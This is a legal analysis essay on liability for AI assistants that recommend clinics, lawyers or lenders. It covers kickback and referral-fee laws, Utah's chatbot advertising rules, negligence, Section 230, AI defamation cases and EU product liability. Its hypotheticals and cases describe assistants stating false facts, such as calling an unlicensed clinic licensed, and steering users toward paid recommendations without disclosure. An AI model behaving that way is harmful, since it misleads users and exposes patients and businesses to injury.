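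Suppose a rehabilitation clinic pays an operator $40 for each click on a labelled ad below an answer about addiction. EKRA applies to the clinic even if all its patients have private insurance. The clinic would argue that it bought advertising, since it pays $40 whether the person who clicks is a student writing an essay or a patient who enrols. That argument is probably right if the ad is accurate and the answer doesn't mention the clinic. It gets weaker if the operator charges per phone call, and weaker still if it charges per admission.

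The Zocdoc opinions do little to help the rehabilitation clinic because they interpret the Anti-Kickback Statute, not EKRA. The clinic would also need to check state law. ChatGPT isn't an obvious place for such an ad, since OpenAI does not list addiction treatment among its approved health categories. But health advertising beside AI answers is already common. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that the marketing-software company SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare questions it put to ChatGPT in July 2026. The figure does not cover personal conversations about health.

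Suppose a law firm pays the operator $800 whenever someone sent by the assistant becomes a client. If the assistant named the firm in its answer, the firm has very likely paid for a recommendation and broken its professional rules, even if the answer labelled the recommendation as paid. If the operator charged a percentage of the legal fee instead, there would be a second problem, with or without the label, because lawyers generally may not share fees with non-lawyers.

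The lawyer-rating website Avvo ran a service that sold legal advice at fixed prices and charged lawyers a marketing fee for each job. In 2017, New York's state bar advised lawyers not to take part, partly because Avvo's ratings and promotional claims amounted to a recommendation. Avvo closed the service the next year. If a numerical rating can count as a recommendation, an AI answer explaining why a firm suits the user almost certainly can. The firm could still pay for clicks on an ordinary labelled ad.

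Suppose an assistant with no information about commissions names one mortgage lender because its rates are good. The user clicks and takes out the loan, and the operator earns $1,000 under an affiliate agreement. The CFPB's opinion repeats a 1996 government statement that a system that lists a single provider with basic information offers little or no service beyond a referral, so the payment may be an illegal fee. The operator's best defence is that it chose the lender on merit. This answers an accusation of bias but doesn't show that the lender paid for anything beyond the referral.

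A table that ranks twenty lenders by annual cost, with each lender paying the same reasonable fee, would be much safer. RESPA would not apply to a credit card or a payday loan, so a commission on either may be lawful if the operator is honest about it and holds any licence that state law requires. Borrowers therefore have less protection on payday loans, which several models readily promoted in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

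No published US decision seems to apply any of these rules to a referral written by a language model. The first ruling may depend on whether the court treats the answer as the operator's own recommendation or as closer to a page of search results.

### Britain and Germany

English law relies more on disclosure. Parliament banned referral fees in personal-injury cases from April 2013, and solicitors may not pay for referrals of clients who face criminal proceedings. In most other cases, a solicitor can pay an introducer if the client knows about it. The law firm's $800 payment could therefore be lawful for a divorce case but not for a car-accident injury claim.

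UK mortgage brokers routinely earn commission from lenders and disclose it. An operator that did the same would probably need authorisation from the financial regulator, because introducing borrowers to lenders is a regulated activity. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers owed them no duty of loyalty, so the lenders' commissions were not bribes. One customer still won, largely because of the size of the undisclosed commission, which equalled 55% of the total cost of the credit.

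German doctors may not pay for patient referrals, but in 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a dental website to take a share of the dentist's fee. Patients posted their treatment plans, other dentists offered prices, and the patient chose. The court saw the payment as a charge for using the marketplace, not for a referral. On that reasoning, an assistant that collects offers from several clinics and lets the patient pick would face less legal risk than one that picks for them.

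### Advertising by mental-health chatbots

Utah has gone furthest in regulating what a chatbot may advertise to someone who confides in it. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), which took effect on May 7, 2025, allows a mental-health chatbot to advertise a specific product or service in a conversation only if it clearly labels the ad and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product. The company may not use what the user writes to decide whether to show an ad, what to advertise or how to present it, except that it may use the conversation to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself.

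The second rule is stricter than a labeling requirement. If a user writes about panic attacks, the company can't respond with an ad for a clinic that treats them, even if the ad is clearly marked. It also can't sell the user's messages or identifiable health information to the clinic, which rules out the usual form of lead selling. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500, so a thousand unlawful ads could bring up to $2.5 million in fines if each ad counted separately.

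The law explicitly lets a chatbot recommend a specific licensed professional, but it doesn't require the recommendation to be unpaid. A company might therefore claim that this exception covers recommendations a therapist has paid for. The better reading is that a paid recommendation is an advertisement and needs the label, but a court would have to decide. The definition of a mental-health chatbot also excludes systems that only analyse a person's messages to connect them with a human therapist. A paid matching service could therefore escape these advertising limits, though the kickback laws might still apply to it.

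The Utah law covers a general assistant only if its conversations resemble those with a therapist and either its maker presents it as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental-health condition, or a reasonable person would believe it can. The law probably doesn't cover an assistant that someone uses mainly for recipes. Whether it does is less clear when the same person discusses depression with the assistant every night.

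Most of the later state laws regulate how companies advertise AI therapy, not which ads a chatbot may show. Vermont's law, in force since June 2026, bars companies from advertising mental-health services to the public unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) describes a similar restriction in Rhode Island and a Tennessee ban on AI systems that advertise themselves as qualified mental-health professionals. These laws don't directly address a clinic that pays a chatbot's maker for a mention.

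A California bill, SB 1119, comes closer to Utah's approach for younger users. Among other requirements, companies would have to stop children's chatbots from advertising products during a conversation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The bill had passed one chamber when *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) recorded its progress.

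## Who is responsible for a bad referral

The bans on referral fees can punish a payment that harmed nobody. A harmed patient's claim for compensation depends mostly on who made the referral, how careful they were, and whether the patient had good reason to rely on it.

Suppose a man in California asks an assistant where he can get an injection for his knee this week. The assistant answers, "Harbour Joint Clinic has licensed specialists and can see you on Thursday." Nobody at Harbour, a clinic made up for this example, holds a medical licence. The injection infects his knee, and he needs two operations and misses three months of work.

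As of early December 2026, there seems to be no reported suit over a provider that an AI assistant recommended, and no court seems to have decided such a case. The closest suit concerns medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor accuses ChatGPT of giving him dangerous advice that led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung). A judge in the Harbour case would have to reason from older decisions about magazines, guidebooks and lawyers, and from a few recent ones about chatbots.

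### Whom the patient could sue

| Possible defendant | Why he might sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour, the named provider | It treated him without a licence and injured him | It may have no money or insurance |
| The operator | Its assistant sent him there | He must show that it owed him a duty of care, and it may have a defence under Section 230 |
| The model's developer, if that is another company | Its model makes up facts about clinics | It had little control over how the operator used the model |
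| An advertiser, such as a company that sells leads to Harbour | Its ad misled him | He must show that the ad, not the answer, sent him there |
| The website the assistant read | It published a false claim about Harbour | Section 230 usually protects it if Harbour wrote the listing |

The clinic, Harbour, is the obvious defendant, but malpractice insurance rarely covers unlicensed treatment, and Harbour may have closed by the time of the trial. The man would then seek damages from the operator, which could owe a lot even if it was only slightly to blame.

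Say a jury puts his loss at $200,000, made up of $120,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $80,000 for pain. It assigns 80% of the blame to Harbour, 15% to the operator and 5% to the man for not checking. Some states would make the operator pay only its share, which is $30,000. In California, each defendant can owe all of the economic loss, less the man's 5%, but only its share of the damages for pain. If Harbour can't pay, the operator owes 0.95 × $120,000 + 0.15 × $80,000 = $126,000.

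### A false statement about the clinic

The man's most natural claim is negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly telling someone something false that they reasonably act on. The best-known chatbot case of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and then applied. Air Canada refused because a page on its site, which the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel.

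Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that Air Canada had made it negligently, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. The tribunal found all five. It rejected what it took to be Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

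Low (2024), writing to other law scholars a few days later, thought the tribunal was plainly right that a company is responsible for what its technology tells customers. Steve Hedley, in the same exchange, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The ruling does not bind other courts. The tribunal also left open whether a contract term could have protected Air Canada, because the airline never produced the relevant terms.

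The bigger difficulty is that Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to a customer, while the assistant was describing somebody else's clinic, perhaps to a person who uses the assistant for free. The operator would argue that it had no special knowledge of Harbour and owed the man no duty. US courts are more willing to find a duty when false information leads to physical injury than when it costs someone money, so his infected knee makes his case stronger than Moffatt's would have been in the United States.

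He would still have to show carelessness. One guide, which the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, is that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose one referral in 400,000 ends in a $200,000 injury at the hands of an unlicensed practitioner. The expected loss is then $0.50 per referral. If looking up licences costs $0.02 per referral and prevents four-fifths of these injuries, the operator saves patients $0.40 for 2 cents. These numbers are invented, but where a state's register is online, it would be hard to argue that the check costs too much.

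### A name without a false statement

If the assistant had written only "Harbour can see you on Thursday", nothing in the answer would have been false. The man would then have had to argue that naming Harbour at all was careless, a claim known as negligent referral.

Courts have mostly applied this idea to professionals. A doctor who refers a patient to a specialist isn't normally liable for the specialist's mistakes, but may be if the doctor had reason to know the specialist was incompetent. In *Tormo v. Yormark* (1975), a federal court in New Jersey held that a lawyer who passes a client to another lawyer must take reasonable care in choosing. It treated the second lawyer's licence as good reason for trust unless there were warning signs. Harbour would fail to meet even this modest duty. The operator would respond that it is neither a doctor nor a lawyer, and no court seems to have extended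 the duty to a general assistant.

A company can also take on a duty by vouching for something. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal. The magazine told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, partly because the publisher used the seal for its own profit. The court did not let her sue as if the publisher had made or sold the shoes.

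When a company recommends a business, its legal duty covers only what it vouched for. After an attacker killed a guest in a motel's car park, the guest's widow sued the automobile club whose guidebook listed the motel. In *Yanase v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (1989), the court found no duty because the club had rated the motel's rooms and facilities, not the safety of the neighbourhood. An operator that advertises "verified clinics" therefore takes on more risk than one that just lists clinics, at least for whatever it says it has verified.

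Operators will probably cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after using an encyclopaedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. Unlike the book, the assistant's answer has no separate author, and it responded to one man's request rather than addressing the general public.

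*Winter* also makes a product-liability claim harder, because the court refused to treat the book's ideas as a product. Courts may treat software differently. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let claims go ahead over the design of a chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. The man would therefore have a better chance if he challenged the design of a system that recommends clinics without checking their licences, rather than the sentence about Harbour.

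He could also sue under state consumer-protection laws. Under many of them, he would not have to prove carelessness, only that the claim about licensed specialists was likely to mislead and caused him a loss. Many also limit recovery to money lost in the transaction, so he might get back the price of the injection but not compensation for his knee. The FTC can pursue the operator for deception, but private citizens can't sue under the FTC Act.

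### Section 230

In the United States, an operator may be able to avoid these questions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". In the standard example, given in *Does Section 230 Protect AI?* (Brown, 2026), someone who defames a person on Facebook is responsible for the post, and Meta is not. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a single statement can have more than one content provider.

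The case against protecting AI answers starts from that definition. If no web page said that Harbour's specialists were licensed, the assistant created the claim, and nobody else provided it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would go beyond what Section 230 protects. Volokh and Bambauer take the same view in *Can AI Libel You?*.

Operators can argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* calls this the "remix" argument and replies that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, which doesn't excuse them when the result is defamatory. But older cases give operators some support. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a search preview put a man's name next to words about an unrelated child-indecency case, and Section 230 still protected Google. In *Marshall's Locksmith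 Service v. Google* (2019), legitimate locksmiths complained that search engines showed fraudulent competitors on their maps. The court held that turning the fraudsters' own location claims into map pins did not make the search engines the source of those claims.

The defence probably depends on where the false word came from.

| Source of the word "licensed" | The operator's Section 230 defence |
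|---|---|
| The model made it up | Weak |
| Harbour's website says it, and the answer repeats it as fact | Disputed |
| The answer quotes Harbour's website and names it as the source | Fairly strong |

This gives an operator a reason to attribute claims, which would also help patients. The choice of Harbour over other clinics is a separate issue. Several appeals courts have held that Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms, but in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court treated a platform's recommendations as its own speech.

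No appeals court seems to have decided whether Section 230 protects text that a generative model writes for a user. The nearest rulings concern advertising. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, compares two cases about scam Facebook ads for Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the court rejected the Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the ads' wording. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs focused on how Meta's algorithm spread the ads, and the court accepted the defence. The investors in *Bouck* later lost anyway because federal securities law overrode their claims.

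Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* reports a 2024 ruling that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. The pattern so far is that Section 230 covers AI that removes or ranks other people's content but may not cover AI that writes content. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI, at least early in a case.

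Losing the argument over Section 230 protection early in a lawsuit has also become more expensive for operators. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it that protection. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) objects that services will have to fight long lawsuits before they can get such claims dismissed. An operator that loses the argument early therefore has more reason to settle with an injured patient.

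### Businesses that an answer describes wrongly

Businesses have sued more readily than users. A business that sues for defamation must generally show that a false factual statement about it reached somebody else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement did harm. A private business can usually establish fault by showing carelessness. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

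Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has one of the clearest cases. Its salespeople noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Customers had read on Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, but no such lawsuit existed. The complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim. One customer backed out of a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false.

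Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested these figures yet. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of real losses. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had taken 87 days to ask for a transfer to federal court, and the deadline was 30.

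A Munich court went further in May 2026 and held Google liable for defamation in an AI Overview, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Someone had searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme. The AI Overview said the publisher was known for disreputable practices and linked it to other companies in ways none of the cited pages did. The publisher's lawyers complained on February 2, and a similar answer appeared on February 10.

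The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because Google alone controlled the system, the system had organised the material into a new text, and an ordinary search did not produce the same claims. The judges added that the lighter rules for search engines did not apply, because people need search engines to navigate the internet but can manage without AI summaries. They were also concerned that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the false claims existed only in the overview.

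The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reports that the injunction was preliminary and that Google said it would appeal. In an earlier case, plastic surgeons lost in Frankfurt because the court found that the overview they objected to was not false when read in full. But the Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a wrong answer.

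Cases brought by individuals matter to clinics because they show how courts treat complaints sent to an AI company. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), the activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and kept doing so after he wrote to Google's legal department. In July, the judge let the case proceed, partly because those letters could help prove that Google knew. Google had moved to dismiss, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to others or the necessary state of mind. It did not base its motion on Section 230, and it assumed for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory. The ruling is weak evidence of who will win, because Delaware requires only that a claim be possible at this stage.

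These suits are still rare. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a series by the law professor Eugene Volokh, counted the eighth and ninth in US courts during 2026. A clinic that finds a false statement about itself should report it in writing and keep dated copies of the answers, because an operator that has received a complaint can't easily claim it didn't know.

A business that an assistant merely leaves out has much weaker grounds to sue. An answer that names Riverside but not Lakeside contains no false statement about Lakeside, and operators have no general duty to mention every clinic. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court treated search rankings as protected opinions. More recently, the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske sued Google over the traffic that AI Overviews took from them. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that a federal judge sided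 with Google because the claims rested on an "expectation" rather than an agreement. Lakeside would have a stronger case if it could prove that Riverside had paid the operator to exclude it, because it could then argue deception or unfair competition.

### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

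A patient in Berlin who went to a clinic like Harbour might benefit because the court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. That would help where an assistant gives a different answer each time. The company remains liable even if the clinic also caused the injury, and it can't exclude its liability in the terms of service. If the company built its assistant on another company's defective model, the patient could sue both.

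The directive does little about financial loss. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and lost or corrupted personal data. The Berlin patient could recover wages lost because of the infection. A shopper who paid €400 to a fake shop could not claim under it, and neither could a borrower whom an assistant sent to an expensive lender. The Munich publisher couldn't either, because only individuals can claim and harm to reputation doesn't count. All three would have to rely on national law, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

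Even for injuries, it is uncertain whether a bad referral makes a product defective. The directive's preamble excludes information itself from product liability, including the content of media files and e-books. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An operator will argue that "go to Harbour" is also just wrong advice. The patient can reply that a newspaper doesn't select a clinic for the person reading it, and that the AI system is defective because it makes referrals without checking licences. That reply seems reasonable, but its success will remain uncertain until courts rule on it.

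The starting date could also cause disputes. The old directive, which did not clearly cover software, still applies to products already on the market. Companies constantly update their assistants, so courts will have to decide which updates are substantial enough to create a new product.

### Payment, warnings and completed bookings

An operator does not lose Section 230 protection just because it was paid to show an ad. If Harbour writes a false ad and the operator shows it below an answer, the operator can use Section 230 as a defence, as Meta has. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta was still relying on it in August against claims over investment ads that used real advisers' faces. But some advertising tools now rewrite headlines automatically. If the operator's tool added the word "licensed" to the headline, the case would look more like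 *Bouck*.

A payment that put Harbour into the answer itself would weaken the operator's legal position more. As in *Hanberry*, the operator would have profited from the recommendation, which makes a duty of care easier to justify. Hiding the payment could itself be deceptive, and where the law bans such payments, the man could use the violation as evidence of negligence.

Courts disagree about how far a disclaimer protects the company that gives it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, explains that OpenAI won in a Georgia court because its disclaimers meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and because its extensive work to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent. Mealey's (2026) reports that Google made a similar argument in Illinois against an author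 whom AI Overviews had described as a murderer serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge let part of that case proceed in September, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

The Munich judges rejected the argument. Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW that they called the overview "a self-contained statement" and found nothing in it to suggest it was unreliable.

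A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" should count for little in the Harbour case, because it appears with every answer and doesn't help anyone tell a good clinic from a bad one. An operator that promotes its assistant as a way to find a doctor also can't easily argue that nobody should believe it. But if the answer had included a specific warning, such as "I could not confirm that Harbour's staff are licensed, so check the state board before booking", relying on it without checking would have been much less reasonable. The man's share of the blame would rise well above 5%, and his claim for misrepresentation might fail.

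When an agent books the appointment itself, the user has no chance to act on a warning. The operator may also lose the protection of Section 230, which covers publishing. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), rental websites challenged a city rule against taking bookings for unregistered homes. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not apply, because the sites could check the city's register before completing a booking without changing what they published. A rule against booking appointments with unlicensed clinics would work in much the same way.

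Online retail cases suggest how far a company's responsibility might go once it handles the sale. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for another seller's laptop battery because Amazon had stored it, taken the payment and shipped it. Other states differ. *8th Circ. Defers To Minn. High Court On Amazon Fire Liability* (Payne, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court asked Minnesota's highest court to decide whether Amazon is liable for a $3.8 million fire caused by a seller's phone battery. An agent's operator usually neither stores nor ships anything, and these rules cover goods and not medical treatment, so they would fit a defective knee brace better than Harbour's injection.

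Blaming the AI agent itself is unlikely to work. Techdirt describes an August 2026 ruling that, under the federal hacking law, a person and not the AI agent "accesses" a computer, and says the hard part is working out which person. US law generally allows software to make a binding contract for its user, so a user may owe a genuine clinic for an unwanted appointment the agent booked. The user would then have to recover the money from the agent's operator, if the operator's terms of service allow that.

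### Strict duties or vague answers

The argument for strict duties is that the operator can prevent these injuries far more easily than patients can. It can check a register once for thousands of users and learn from complaints that no single patient sees. It also profits from the service. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues more generally that AI-generated text increasingly causes real harm and that US courts should hold the companies behind it accountable.

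The argument against holding operators liable is that they would stop naming anyone. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) predicts that answer engines will become cautious and leave out businesses they have ambiguous information about. Craigslist reacted similarly after Congress narrowed Section 230 for sex trafficking in 2018. It closed its entire personal-ads section in the United States, although most of the ads had nothing to do with trafficking.

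The earlier figures show why an operator might do this even when referrals benefit patients overall. Suppose the operator earns $0.08 per referral. Licence checks cost $0.02 and reduce the expected harm from $0.50 to $0.10.

| Rule | What the operator does | Operator's result per referral | Harm that patients bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Names clinics without checking | Gains $0.08 | $0.50 |
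| Liability only if it fails to check | Checks, then names clinics | Gains $0.06 | $0.10 |
| Strict liability for every injury | Stops naming clinics, because it would lose $0.04 | Nothing | None from referrals, but patients get no names |

A good referral might save a patient weeks of searching, but the operator receives almost none of that benefit, and under strict liability it would pay for all the harm from a bad one. That gives it a reason to stop making referrals, though higher revenue or cheaper insurance could change this. It would probably drop small, new clinics first, because referring a patient to a new clinic with three surgeons carries more risk than referring one to a famous hospital and brings in no more money.

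Holding an operator liable for failing to make cheap, specific checks avoids most of this problem. An operator that refers users to a clinic would have to confirm the clinic's current licence wherever a public register allows it, correct errors after a complaint, and not state as fact what it hasn't confirmed. It would not have to guarantee a good result. Stricter liability makes more sense for an operator that calls a provider "verified" or books without asking the user, because it has then made the decision the patient would otherwise have made.

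It would also be fair to consider the user's own conduct. Law professor Jess Miers told Reason that liability is hard to justify when a company has reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them. That would excuse an operator whose user tricked the assistant into recommending Harbour, but not one whose user simply asked for an appointment this week.
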